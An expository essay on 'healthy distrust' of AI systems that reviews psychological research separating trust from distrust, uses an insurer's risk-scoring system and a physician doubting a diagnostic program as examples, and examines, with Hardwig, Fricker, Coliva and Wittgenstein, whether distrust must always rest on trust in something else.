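# Healthy distrust of AI and the trust it depends on

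## What is healthy distrust of AI?

Healthy distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is distrust that is justified and that suits both the system and the way people use it. The idea responds to a large body of work on "trustworthy AI", in which engineers and regulators list the properties a system should have (such as fairness, robustness, privacy and transparency) and expect people to trust it as a result. Several researchers in psychology, computer science and philosophy, many of them at the German universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, think this approach is incomplete. AI systems still make mistakes, and organisations sometimes use them against the interests of the people they assess. In either case, distrusting the system may be a better response than trusting it.

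Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, give the example of a health insurer that scores customers' future risk of many illnesses and uses the scores to raise premiums or refuse cover. Suppose independent agencies have certified that the scoring system meets every requirement and regulation. A customer would probably still distrust it, and Paaßen and colleagues offer three reasons why she might be right. The company stands to profit from overestimating risk, even if it has never done so. She cannot see how the system calculates her score. And perhaps no machine should make such a high-stakes decision. None of these reasons requires her score to be wrong. A clearer explanation of the score might resolve the second, but no improvement to the algorithm would address the other two.

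### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance and trust are different. Reliance is acting on what a person or system says or does. A doctor who prescribes what the software recommends relies on it, whatever she thinks of it. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to rely on someone or something under risk and uncertainty. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) applies this definition to AI. The definition comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust in organisations, in which trust requires vulnerability. A person who risks nothing can cooperate without trusting anybody.

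Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a person or system that would justify trusting them. For people, Mayer and his co-authors named ability, benevolence and integrity. Automation researchers later translated these into what a machine does, how it works and why somebody built it.

People's trust in a model often doesn't match how trustworthy it is. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that some people will not trust even the most trustworthy model, and that people often trust models that do not deserve it, partly because trust also depends on a person's expertise and personality. Reliance also depends on more than trust in the machine. They cite a 1994 study in which Lee and Moray found that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. So a self-assured operator may ignore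 a machine that a hesitant one would use, even if both trust it equally.

Calibrated trust, which many authors call appropriate trust, is trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. People whose trust is badly calibrated tend to over-rely on the system, following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right. Researchers agree on this rough picture, but *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single definition in the field. The review traces the disagreement back to 1994, when Bauhs and Cooke defined calibration as a relation between users' reliance, which is a behaviour, and a system's reliability, while Lee and Moray defined it as a correspondence between a person's trust, which is an attitude, and the automation's capability. The difference matters because Bauhs and Cooke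 found that information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A later definition, which Peters and Visser quote from an American research programme on explainable AI, treats appropriate trust as the skill of knowing when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to.

Distrust is a wary or negative stance towards relying on someone or something, which is more than a lack of trust. Somebody who has never used a chatbot may neither trust nor distrust it. This is withheld trust, in which a person suspends judgement about whether to rely on something. Paaßen and colleagues discuss a proposal by the psychologist Mayo that people facing possible misinformation withhold both trust and distrust, and consider whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it. Mayo concedes that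 this pause helps only people who already know something about the subject, which makes it least useful to many of those who turn to AI for advice.

### One scale or two

In everyday speech, people treat trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, and so does the 1995 model on which most research about trust in machines is based. If this is right, healthy distrust is just a low level of trust, and the literature on calibrated trust already covers it.

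Peters and Visser think it does not. They argue that raising people's trust cures under-reliance by making them more willing to rely on AI, but lowering it makes them rely less on good and bad outputs alike. To avoid over-reliance, users need to be able to find reasons against relying on AI in a particular case. The 1995 definition doesn't cover this ability, because it describes trust as willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party. Peters and Visser therefore use a rival account from 1998, in which Lewicki, McAllister and Bies argued that trust and distrust are related but separate dimensions. On this account, trust comes from expecting beneficial conduct from someone, and distrust from expecting harmful conduct. People with low trust lack hope and confidence, while people with high distrust are vigilant, sceptical and wary. Because the two expectations differ,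 a person can both trust and distrust someone, or do neither.

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2024) illustrates the four resulting combinations with the example of a chatbot that writes good poems but gives bad scientific references.

| Trust | Distrust | The user of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | is new to it and has no basis for either attitude |
| High | Low | has seen the poems, and may believe the references too |
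| Low | High | has been let down by the references, and avoids it or double-checks everything |
| High | High | lets it write poems and always checks the references |

Scharowski and colleagues prefer the bottom row, which comes close to what most people would mean by a healthy attitude. But the example is weaker evidence for two dimensions than it seems, because the user trusts the chatbot for one task and distrusts it for another. She can be described on a single scale with two scores, a high one for poems and a low one for references. Trust and distrust towards the same system for the same task would be stronger evidence against a single scale. Lewicki and colleagues came closer to this when they described a relationship in which people pursue opportunities and keep monitoring the risks.

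Scharowski and colleagues also ran the largest test of the question for AI. They showed each of 1,485 US residents two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. Each participant saw one system perform well and the other badly. The bad chatbot produced false statements, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown, and the bad car did not appear to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants filled in the questionnaire most often used to measure trust in automation, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, seven expressing trust ("The AI is reliable") and five expressing distrust ("The AI is deceptive"). Its creators considered the two groups opposites, and researchers commonly reverse the scores on the distrust items and add all twelve into one score.

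A single underlying attitude did not account well for the pattern of answers. The single-attitude model scored 0.157 on a standard index of misfit, and a model with separate factors for trust and distrust scored 0.110. A good model should score below 0.06. Trust correlated moderately with positive emotion (0.40), while distrust was almost unrelated to positive emotion (−0.14) and correlated more strongly with negative emotion (0.46). Spain, Bustamante and Bliss also found two factors in a 2008 study of the same questionnaire applied to older kinds of automation.

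This modestly supports the two-dimensional view. The better model still missed the usual standard for fit, and when the researchers looked at the four videos separately, it fit acceptably for only one. They had also dropped two of the twelve statements before testing it, so the second factor can't explain all of the improvement. Trust and distrust were still strongly negatively correlated (−0.67). Scharowski and colleagues say the second factor may come from the wording, since people tend to answer negatively phrased statements differently whatever the topic, and they don't call the question settled. The videos also showed only systems that were plainly good or plainly bad. None showed a useful system with a known weakness, which is where trust and distrust should coexist if they ever do.

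The researchers discarded the statement "I am wary of the AI" because it tracked the trust factor and the distrust factor about equally. Most of the distrust statements they kept concern deception, underhanded behaviour and suspicion of the system's intent. But advocates of healthy distrust want people to have something very close to wariness, and few of them want users to think a language model is scheming. The questionnaire may therefore be a poor measure of healthy distrust, even if it separates trust from distrust. The published version, *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025), keeps the two-factor conclusion and recommends measuring both attitudes.

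Paaßen and colleagues take a compromise model from a review by Basel and Brühl. It places trust and distrust on a single continuum with a neutral zone in the middle, where people are suspicious and look for more information before they lean either way. In his doctoral dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, Peters (2025) calls this model an interesting alternative that his earlier papers had neglected. He prefers to treat trust and distrust as two separate dimensions but says the matter is still under debate. He admits that his own experiments could not settle it because they measured each attitude with only one question.

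Much of the case for healthy distrust holds whether or not trust and distrust are opposites. A low score on a single trust scale can come from bad experience or from no experience, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. They therefore have reason to ask people about distrust directly, even if they believe the two are opposites. Yet Scharowski and colleagues cite a survey of the field in which only 6% of papers on human–AI interaction measured and reported distrust.

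### Distrust of outputs and distrust of a practice

The phrase "healthy distrust" covers two ideas that can give opposite verdicts on the same case.

Peters and Visser treat healthy distrust as a tool for using AI well. They describe a user with a "warranted critical stance towards the AI's outputs" who has no general objection to using the system. On this view, distrust is healthy if it leads people to catch bad outputs, but not if it leads them to throw away good ones. Visser and colleagues share this aim, and the 2025 version of their survey again ties trust and distrust to appropriate reliance. Peters's dissertation opens with an example. He asked a search engine for synonyms of "aligns well", and the AI summary at the top of the page gave him German translations. He noticed the mistake, ignored the summary and used the thesaurus link below it. Lawyers who filed court papers citing cases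 that ChatGPT had invented did not catch the error.

Peters himself identifies a problem with this goal. To rely on a system whenever it is right and never when it is wrong, a user would need to understand the task perfectly. She would then hardly need the system, and with nothing uncertain, she would have no occasion to trust or distrust it. A more realistic aim is a sense of where errors are likely, though users will sometimes suspect errors that aren't there and sometimes miss real ones. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) accordingly include the mere suspicion that an error could be present in healthy distrust, and argue that measuring people's trust and reliance is not enough to capture it. Experiments will have to show whether instructing people to be distrustful helps them, and the early results are not encouraging.

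Paaßen and colleagues define distrust more broadly, as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly affective, towards a particular way of using AI in a particular social setting. They also describe it as the intuition that something is not right about the practice. This distrust is therefore directed at what an organisation does with the system, including who holds power over whom, and a person may be justified in feeling it simply because she wants to assert her autonomy against automation. They suggest that it may even be a virtue. The insurance customer fits this description. If her score were perfectly accurate, then on Peters and Visser's account she would have no wrong output to reject, and refusing to believe the score would be a mistake, but Paaßen and colleagues could still call her distrust healthy.

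Someone can also have reason to distrust an AI's output without objecting to its use. For example, a person who has no objection to drafting a birthday speech with a chatbot would still do well to check the dates. Peters makes the same distinction between distrust during an interaction with AI and distrust about using AI at all. The second kind covers both developers' decisions to apply AI to a task and users' decisions to take it up, but his experiments concern only distrust during an interaction.

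Paaßen and colleagues explain the customer's position using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which is possible damage that follows from one's own decision, and danger, which is possible damage that comes from outside. Getting wet in the rain was only a danger before people could buy umbrellas, but it is now a risk for anyone who leaves home without one. The insurer takes a risk because it chose to adopt the scoring system, while the customer had no say, so the system is a danger to her. Because Luhmann tied trust to risk, Paaßen and colleagues conclude that from his perspective it makes no sense to expect people in her position to trust AI at all. These people can still take a critical view of the institution that uses it.

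The wider idea has obvious drawbacks because it includes hesitation that comes before any reasoning. Paaßen and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over their distrust before it may use a helpful system. They answer that the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft makes delay worthwhile for many present uses, because delay gives people time to learn what they need and to deliberate. That reply is reasonable for a new benefits-scoring system but much less so for a tool that would find tumours earlier, where waiting also harms people. It also doesn't give the institution a way to tell which hesitation to wait for.

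A test for healthy distrust is easier to state when the distrust is of an AI's outputs. If someone can establish the correct answers, an observer can count how often the user wrongly accepted or rejected the machine's answers. Such a count can't show whether the customer is right to distrust her insurer. Paaßen and colleagues say that healthy distrust needs some basis in knowledge, reasoning or at least intuition, which she must in turn trust.

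These ideas come from a small group of connected researchers. Ingrid Scharlau, a psychologist at Paderborn, co-wrote both the survey by Visser and the paper by Paaßen, *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, and she supervised the dissertation by Peters. Peters writes that the AI literature lacks an explicit notion of healthy distrust, with that paper as the one recent exception, but his connection to Scharlau means this assessment is not independent. A Paderborn University record last updated in November 2025 still listed the paper as a preprint and noted no journal publication.

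### Can anyone distrust a machine?

Some philosophers would object that only persons can be trusted. Paaßen and colleagues report the argument from Ori Freiman, who has discussed the charge that talk of trusting artefacts is a category mistake. On this view, genuine trust exposes a person to betrayal. If a friend lets her down, she loses whatever he was supposed to do for her, and the friendship suffers too; she may feel used or slighted. It is hard to see how a car could betray its driver. People rely on cars because cars will probably work, and the objectors would say that people rely on AI in the same way. Critics also suspect that industry and politicians talk of trustworthy AI to win customers.

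The argument also applies to distrust. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley held that to distrust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it but not rely on them to meet it. A kettle has no commitments, so someone who expects it to fail does not distrust it in Hawley's sense. Lewicki and his co-authors' definition similarly includes a tendency to attribute sinister intentions. Paaßen and colleagues accept that this does not transfer to AI, where people often have reason for distrust although nobody intends them harm. They concede that no psychological definition quite suits their purpose, and say they chose the word "distrust" partly for its rhetorical force, to challenge a field that assumes trust is the goal.

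One reply is that if people may not speak of trusting machines, they also lose the language of distrusting them, and can speak only of relying or not relying on them. Juri Viehoff, in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023), includes room for distrust among the things a concept of trust should provide. Without it, the insurance customer cannot adequately describe her position. The insurer relies on the score, while she only lives with the result. "Not relying" describes her both before she has formed any view of the system and after she has become wary of it, so it cannot express what changed.

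Hawley's account still allows her to say that she distrusts the insurer, which has commitments to its customers and may fail to meet them. This is probably a more accurate description of the worry about profit, and it identifies someone who can be held responsible. It fits the worry about the score's opacity less well, and it does not fit at all with Peters's wariness of a search summary that no one wrote to mislead him.

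The case for healthy distrust does not require the stronger notion of trust. If trust is willingness to rely on something despite risk, and distrust is wariness about oneself or others relying on it, then people can trust or distrust a machine without supposing that it has promised them anything. They can reserve feelings of betrayal for the people who build, sell and use it.

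## Why would distrust have to rest on trust?

The customer who distrusts her insurer's scoring system believes the company profits from high scores. If someone asked how she knew, she might mention a newspaper article, a friend in the industry or common sense about business. Whichever she names, she trusts it enough to let it shape her view of the score, so her distrust of the system depends on trust in something else.

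Paaßen and colleagues argue that all healthy distrust rests on trust. They start from the Enlightenment ideal of a citizen who accepts claims because of inquiry and argument, never just because an authority makes them. This ideal is difficult to meet in a modern society, where specialists divide up the work of finding things out and the citizen has to trust the systems they work in. Better methods of inquiry don't remove this need for trust. A new scanner or statistical test gives her more reasons for her beliefs, but it also adds to the things she has to trust without understanding them.

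### The argument step by step

Four steps turn this observation into a regress:

1. Distrust is healthy only if it has a ground, such as knowledge, reasoning or intuition.
2. Anyone who uses a ground trusts its source.
3. That trust needs a ground of its own.
4. Anyone who uses this further ground trusts its source as well, so the demand repeats.

Paaßen and colleagues stop at the second step and don't require this trust to rest on anything further. They follow the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people always take some things for granted while doubting others, and that this is a problem only for those who expect too much of philosophy.

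The demand for further grounds is much older. Ancient writers credited it to Agrippa, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the first century CE. According to this argument, anyone who keeps answering "How do you know?" ends in one of three ways. The answers go on for ever, each resting on another, or they circle back so that a claim helps to support itself, or the person stops at something she has no support for.

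The claim that healthy distrust needs a ground is fairly safe. People can distrust a machine for no reason, but nobody recommends it. The ground can be a moral judgement as well as evidence of errors. One of the customer's possible worries was that no machine should make such a high-stakes decision, and in judging this she trusts her own sense of right and wrong. Paaßen and colleagues suggest a harder case, in which the impulse to assert one's autonomy may justify distrust. An impulse isn't a claim about anything, so it has no source to trust. But someone who says that the impulse justifies her distrust is making a claim about the value of autonomy, and she can be asked what supports it.

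### A physician's chain

Paaßen and colleagues use medical diagnosis to illustrate how distrust depends on trust. They say that to distrust an AI system's diagnosis in a healthy way, a user needs at least some experience with that diagnosis, and that she trusts that experience over the system when they conflict.

Suppose a program reads a chest X-ray and reports pneumonia. The physician who ordered the X-ray suspects a blood clot in the lung, because the patient reminds her of earlier patients who had clots. This is a good reason only if she remembers those patients accurately and they did have clots. She learned of the clots only from follow-up records, after a radiologist had interpreted a second scan and a clerk had attached the report to the right file. The records also have gaps, so if she once treated a clot as pneumonia and the patient went to another hospital a week later, she may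 still remember the case as a success.

She knew which signs to look for because teachers and textbooks had taught her. The textbook writers summarised trials they had not run, and the people who ran the trials relied on nurses to record symptoms and statisticians to analyse them. She probably knows little about any of this work. Wittgenstein admitted that he trusted physics textbooks even though he had only scattered and limited evidence of how people produce them, as Coliva recounts in *Hinge trust* (2025).

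A physician who orders a blood test also relies on the laboratory. She reads a number from an analyser that a technician has calibrated with samples from the manufacturer. If she is still unsure, she asks a colleague, whose judgement comes from a similar mixture of training, books and records.

All three of Agrippa's outcomes are possible here. The physician could keep asking who checked the manufacturer's samples, who checked that checker, and so on. She could find circular reasoning in the laboratory's normal range, because laboratories set it by testing people they presume to be healthy, and doctors decide who is healthy partly from blood tests. In practice she would stop somewhere, perhaps by trusting her own memory or assuming that her colleagues do not invent results.

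People with technical training also have to trust something in order to distrust an AI. Paaßen and colleagues imagine an experienced computer scientist who knows no medicine but distrusts a medical AI's result because he notices artefacts in the image. He relies on what he has learned about how such systems fail. If he inspected the software instead, he would rely on his code editor, on the disassembler that turns machine code back into readable instructions, and on the hardware that runs them both. Paaßen and colleagues argue that reading a program's code and using the program are different perspectives on it, and that each has to take something for granted. They are responding to some theorists of technology who supposed that anyone who understands how a machine works can judge it without relying on anything further.

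### Knowledge that nobody can check alone

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives the best reason to think that the physician is depending on people, though she might say that she is simply using evidence and not trusting its source. He considers a layperson who believes something on an expert's word. The layperson has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge how good it is and may not understand it. She can, however, have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. Her evidence is about the expert and adds nothing to the case for the claim itself.

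Distrusting an expert doesn't end this dependence. Hardwig says that he may suspect his doctor of incompetence, but he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm or dispel the suspicion. If he asks other doctors about her, he still depends on experts, because he is relying on them to judge her. Hardwig allows an important exception for laypeople who have reason to think that an expert is biased or dishonest. They can refuse to defer without being able to assess the expert's work. The insurance customer's worry about profit is an example. She needs no actuarial training to have it, though she needs to be right about how the company makes its money.

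Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who measured how often a beam of light produced a rare kind of particle. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different regions then searched more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. One member told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require.

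Hardwig insists that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, but in the physics case no one person has all of it. In his view, either individuals can know things without having the evidence for them, or the community knows and no single member does. He leaves the choice to the reader. He also points out that most footnotes in research papers are appeals to authority, so a physician who looks up the original trial will find that the researchers who ran it relied on others too.

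Hardwig's 1985 paper is mostly about dependence and deference. His 1991 sequel, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, is explicitly about trust. Neither paper treats this dependence as a defect. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, takes up Hardwig's cases and proposes how beliefs held on trust can be justified and amount to knowledge.

### Can observation replace trust in other people?

David Hume thought that people could justify their trust in others from their own experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes his view that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony, which is what other people tell us. But he held that people should believe testimony only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. If he was right, the physician's chain would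 lead back to things she has seen for herself, and her trust in other people would rest on trust in her own senses and memory.

C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that Hume's account depends on an ambiguity in the word "observation". If Hume meant each person's own observations, nobody has made nearly enough of them. Most people have never watched a birth or checked a map of the world against the coastline, yet they accept what others say about both. If he meant the observations of people in general, each person knows of nearly all of them through reports, so the justification assumes that reports are reliable. The physician faces the same problem. She may have compared a few dozen of a radiologist's readings with what surgeons later found, but she read most of the surgeons' findings in their notes.

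Philosophers call Hume's position reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of other sources. Coady belongs to the anti-reductionists, who think people may accept testimony without first deriving its reliability from other sources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-reductionists hold that people can learn so much from testimony only because they belong to a community of knowers.

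Elizabeth Fricker defends a more limited demand for evidence than Hume's. Hume wanted to justify testimony in general, whereas Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, asks whether someone has grounds to trust a particular speaker on a particular topic. She argues against Richard Foley, who holds that people who trust their own minds are under pressure to trust other people's too, if they are to be consistent, since others have similar faculties and grew up under similar influences. Fricker replies that people can use their own faculties to learn who around them is reliable about what. She thinks they should accept someone's word on a subject when they have empirical grounds to think that person is an expert on it.

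But she does not want people to refuse to take anyone's word for anything, an attitude she thinks is close to incoherent. Anyone who admits that the radiologist knows the patient has a clot must also accept that the patient has one. So someone who takes nobody's word cannot admit that the radiologist knows about the clot until he has confirmed it for himself.

Fricker's advice describes careful people well. A good physician learns which radiologist tends to miss small clots. But the advice does not eliminate the need for trust, because evidence about one speaker often comes from others. Fricker counts a person's institutional standing as possible evidence of trustworthiness, and a patient learns of a doctor's standing from registers and certificates that other people maintain. Her view supports the demand that trust should have a ground, but she concedes that nobody can fully meet it in one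 case, because nobody can show that their own mental faculties are reliable without using them.

### What does "trust" mean in the argument?

Another objection is that the argument sounds convincing only because "trust" changes meaning partway through. The objection relies on Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between mere reliance and trust that can be betrayed. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates the distinction with a lecturer who treats a colleague's daily walk past the door as a signal to go and teach. If the colleague stays at home one day, the lecturer may be disappointed, but it would be a betrayal only if the colleague had promised to knock and didn't.

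In Baier's sense of trust, the physician does not trust the blood analyser or her own memory, so it is false that anyone who uses a ground for distrust trusts its source. If trust just means reliance, the claim is true but hardly surprising, since people who doubt one thing rely on another.

Fricker thinks that everyday talk of trust is confused in a different way. People use the word when they count on someone to keep an undertaking, such as a promise to water the garden. They also use it for what she calls epistemic faith, relying on something without evidence. The two often don't occur together. A person may have years of evidence that an old friend keeps his word, but it would be odd, and insulting to the friend, to say that she therefore doesn't trust him. This confusion makes the regress sound worse than it is. People can easily hear "the physician trusts the laboratory" as "the physician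 has only faith in the laboratory", but she may know that it has passed every inspection for ten years.

Nguyen proposes a further meaning of trust, that to trust something is to have a settled disposition not to question it. Someone who walks across firm ground while thinking about other things trusts the ground, while someone who tests each step across a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it. Similarly, the physician may use a blood result while wondering whether someone mixed up the samples. But she cannot question everything this way. When she checks the label on the sample, for example, she takes for granted that she can read.

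| Meaning of "trust" | Does the physician trust everything she uses as a ground? |
|---|---|
| Acting on something | Yes |
| Being willing to rely on it despite risk | Usually, though she may use a poor record only because she has no other |
| Not questioning it (Nguyen) | No, she can question some of her grounds as she uses them |
| Counting on someone in a way that makes betrayal possible (Baier) | No, this covers her colleagues but not her instruments |

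Coliva doubts that trust and reliance can be separated in the way Baier suggests. She argues that the words are often interchangeable in ordinary speech, and that the feeling of betrayal is a poor test for telling them apart. She might trust her daughter to put the pasta water on before guests arrive, yet not feel betrayed if her daughter forgot. She also asks what "real" trust and the lesser kind have in common. If it is reliance, then reliance is enough for trust. Coliva prefers to treat trust as unquestioning reliance, whether on people or on things. She would say that someone who drives a car she knows is faulty, because she has no other, is merely using it without trusting or relying on it.

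The regress argument still holds despite the objection if "trust" is used in one modest sense throughout. The psychologists' definition, willingness to rely on something despite risk, fits nearly every link in the physician's chain. Where she uses a source unwillingly, we can say "reliance" instead. Either way, her doubt is only as well founded as the sources behind it. If the follow-up records are wrong about which patients had clots, she has a bad reason for doubting the program.

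It is less clear that reliance always needs a ground. Fricker describes a runner who is fleeing a predator and reaches a ravine with a rickety bridge. She has no evidence that the bridge will hold, but she is right to cross because she will certainly die if she stays. The physician needs more than a justification for acting. She wants a reason to think that the program is wrong about her patient, and a source she was merely gambling on would not give her one. It is therefore reasonable to demand a further ground for relying on her source, at least until someone shows that some sources don't need one.

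### Could someone simply withhold trust?

Agrippa's school recommended suspending judgement. For an AI system, this would mean withholding trust, which seems to need less support than distrust. The physician needs some reason to expect an error before she distrusts the pneumonia report, but she can withhold trust if she just lacks sufficient reason to accept it.

Coliva describes two situations in which this neutral position is rational. In one, a parent is hiring a babysitter for a one-year-old. She has no reason to suspect the applicant, but a mistake could be disastrous, so she checks his references before she trusts him. Coliva calls her reasons prudential because they come from the harm a mistake could do, not from evidence against him. In the other, experts disagree, as they did about face masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and a person waits until most of them agree.

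Both of these people still rely on trust. The parent trusts whoever wrote the references, and the person who waits trusts her own sense of who the experts are. Likewise, the physician can find the report unconvincing only by comparing it with her other beliefs about lungs and X-rays. Withholding trust after thought therefore needs a basis too, although a weaker one is enough. Someone who has never considered the system needs no basis for withholding trust, but that is ignorance and doesn't protect anyone from the system's mistakes.

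The consequences of withholding trust depend on whether one has to act. A reader who is unsure whether a chatbot is right about a Roman emperor can leave the question open for years. But the physician has to treat her patient. A clot in the lung can kill while she waits, and sending the patient home is also a decision. If she sets the report aside, she will have to rely on something else, such as her own suspicion or a further scan.

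Hardwig notices the same limit in cases where the best experts disagree. He says a layperson should then suspend belief, but if that is impossible or undesirable, she will have to form a belief on a basis she admits is not rational. Fricker shows that a person can sometimes act sensibly without settling what to believe. In her example, someone trying to reach safety meets an enemy soldier, who tells him to take the right fork in the road. He has reason not to believe the soldier, but he takes the right fork because it is his only chance of reaching safety. Similarly, the physician could start treatment for both pneumonia and a clot, if that were safe, while she waited for a scan. She would be acting partly on the program's report without trusting it, and she would still rely on the scan to settle the question.

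### What the argument establishes

Three conclusions are easy to confuse: that healthy distrust always involves some trust, that distrust is never justified, and that no distrust is better than any other.

The first two steps of the argument are that healthy distrust needs a ground and that using a ground means trusting its source. If both hold, every case of healthy distrust includes some trust. This rules out the ideal of a sceptic who relies only on what he has verified himself. Paaßen and colleagues add that distrusting everything at once, or even very many things, is not feasible in practice.

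The claim that no distrust is justified needs two more premises: that trust is never acceptable until the person has a ground for it, and that an endless chain, a circle and an unsupported stop are all unacceptable. Both are disputed. Philosophers have defended each of the three outcomes, and some hold that a reliable method can justify a belief even if the believer cannot show that it is reliable. Hardwig also gives a reason to doubt very strict standards. The more a society knows, the smaller the share of its knowledge any one member can check. If people were rational only in believing what they had the evidence for, they would become less rational as knowledge grew, which he finds paradoxical.

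Even if no distrust were fully justified, some forms of it could still be better than others. Denying this requires the further claim that all grounds short of final proof are equally bad. Suppose the physician and a visitor who dislikes computers both distrust the pneumonia report. Neither can trace her grounds back to something that needs no support. But the physician has seen similar patients, has sometimes learned from their records that she was wrong, and would change her mind if a scan showed no clot. None of this is true of the visitor. Paaßen and colleagues accept that every form of distrust depends on trusting something, and they propose to judge whether the distrust is healthy by looking at what is trusted.

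The argument applies equally to trust in AI. Suppose another physician accepts the report because the program did well in a validation study, in which researchers compared its answers with known diagnoses. She trusts the researchers and the hospital records they took the diagnoses from. Other physicians wrote those records, relying on textbooks, laboratories and colleagues. If the regress leaves her colleague's distrust unjustified, it leaves her trust unjustified too. A company therefore can't use the regress to argue that doctors should defer to its software because they can't fully justify their doubts.

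Coliva holds that trust is the default attitude and that distrust becomes rational only after serious or repeated failures. On this view, distrust needs a ground and trust does not. But her main argument concerns the trust children need to learn a language or find out how to check anything. Diagnostic software has no such role, since physicians learn to diagnose pneumonia without it. Coliva also observes that people trust Google Maps with only a rough idea of how it works, but this doesn't show that they should trust a medical program with as little understanding. In her babysitter example, she also allows people to start from a neutral position when the stakes are high, as they are for a patient who may have a clot in her lung.

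## Can the regress stop in an acceptable place?

Few philosophers think an endless chain of grounds could support the physician's distrust of the pneumonia report. Some say the chain can stop at something nobody has evidence for, though they disagree about what makes such a stop acceptable. Others say grounds can support one another in a circle, as long as the circle is large and varied enough. Which answer is right determines what the physician may leave unquestioned when she distrusts the program.

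### Wittgenstein's hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote the notes that make up *On Certainty* between 1949 and his death in 1951. They appeared in 1969, and P. M. S. Hacker published a new edition and translation in 2025. Wittgenstein was responding to G. E. Moore, who had tried to answer sceptics by listing things he said he knew for certain, including that he had hands and that the earth had existed for many years before his birth. Wittgenstein shared Moore's certainty but thought "know" was the wrong word for it, because Moore had no evidence for having hands that was more certain than the claim itself.

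Wittgenstein himself thought that people can doubt some things only by taking others for granted. In §115 he writes that someone who tried to doubt everything would not get as far as doubting anything. A man who checks a sum assumes that the figures on the paper are not changing as he looks at them, and he trusts his memory from one line to the next. If he doubted these things too, a second calculation would be no better than the first. In §§341–343 Wittgenstein compares such certainties to hinges, which "must stay put" if the door is to turn.

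According to Wittgenstein, people would leave hinges unchecked even with unlimited time to investigate, because each new investigation would have to take something for granted. In §509 he adds that a language-game, his term for a shared practice of using words, is possible only if one trusts something, and he points out that he did not write "can trust something". Coliva takes him to mean that people start by relying on their senses and teachers, without first establishing that these are trustworthy, and in this way acquire the methods they later use to judge what is trustworthy.

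Evidence can't support or undermine the hinges themselves in the same way. A geologist can use rock samples to date an eruption only if she already takes it for granted that the earth has existed for a very long time, so the samples can't prove that it has. Apparent evidence against a hinge also counts for little. Coliva gives the example of someone who buys two apples and three pears and then finds only four pieces of fruit. He will look for the missing piece before he doubts that two plus three is five.

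If this is right, it is a mistake to demand a ground for all trust. Someone who answers "How do you know?" several times and ends with "I can read" can reasonably stop there, because she would need that ability to check any further answer.

### Are hinges beliefs?

Philosophers who accept this picture disagree about what attitude people have toward hinges. In *Animal in Epistemology*, Moyal-Sharrock argues that hinges can't be beliefs in propositions, because the regress would then continue. She calls them "animal or unreflective ways of acting", which look like beliefs only once philosophers put them into words. A person who gets out of bed without testing the floor shows this kind of certainty, though she has not concluded that the floor is there.

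Coliva describes the attitude as trust, in her sense of unquestioning reliance. In her view it comes before belief, since belief in the strict sense depends on reasons. Duncan Pritchard denies that the attitude is trust. He argues that people can withdraw trust, at least in principle, but can't decide to stop being certain that they have hands. People can also trust while being unsure, which hinge certainty rules out. Pritchard allows that people believe their hinges in the loose, everyday sense in which a detective believes a hunch. But he thinks they don't believe them in the sense that matters for knowledge, because nobody can hold a belief of that kind while admitting that she has no reason to think it true. People can admit this about a hinge and stay certain of it. A student whose philosophy teacher convinces her that she has no evidence that she has hands will still pick up her bag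 after class, as certain of her hands as before.

The regress ends on both readings, but they differ on whether distrust rests on trust all the way down. If Pritchard is right, the physician's distrust rests on trust in radiologists and records, but that chain of trust ends in something that isn't trust. If Coliva is right, the physician's distrust does rest on trust all the way down, and the last trust needs no ground. Coliva also says that hinge trust involves only dependence, not risk, which puts it outside the psychologists' definition of trust.

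### What can count as a hinge?

A stubborn person might claim that any conviction of his is a hinge and refuse to defend it. The hospital visitor who dislikes computers, for example, might say that their unreliability is one of her certainties. Wittgenstein's defenders can reply that feeling certain of something does not make it a hinge, because other beliefs and actions must also depend on it. Pritchard compares hinges with Cotard's delusion, in which patients are convinced that they are dead. A patient who believes this but keeps paying for life insurance has a certainty that conflicts with her other beliefs and actions. Similarly, the visitor probably trusts her bank balance and her car's brakes, both of which depend on computers.

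Pederneschi, in *An Analysis of Bias and Distrust in Social Hinge Epistemology*, draws on Coliva's work to argue that it is irrational to distrust an informant because of a negative bias about their identity. So hinge epistemologists, who build on Wittgenstein's idea, do not have to accept every deep-rooted suspicion. This reply works less well against someone who lives without computers and distrusts them consistently.

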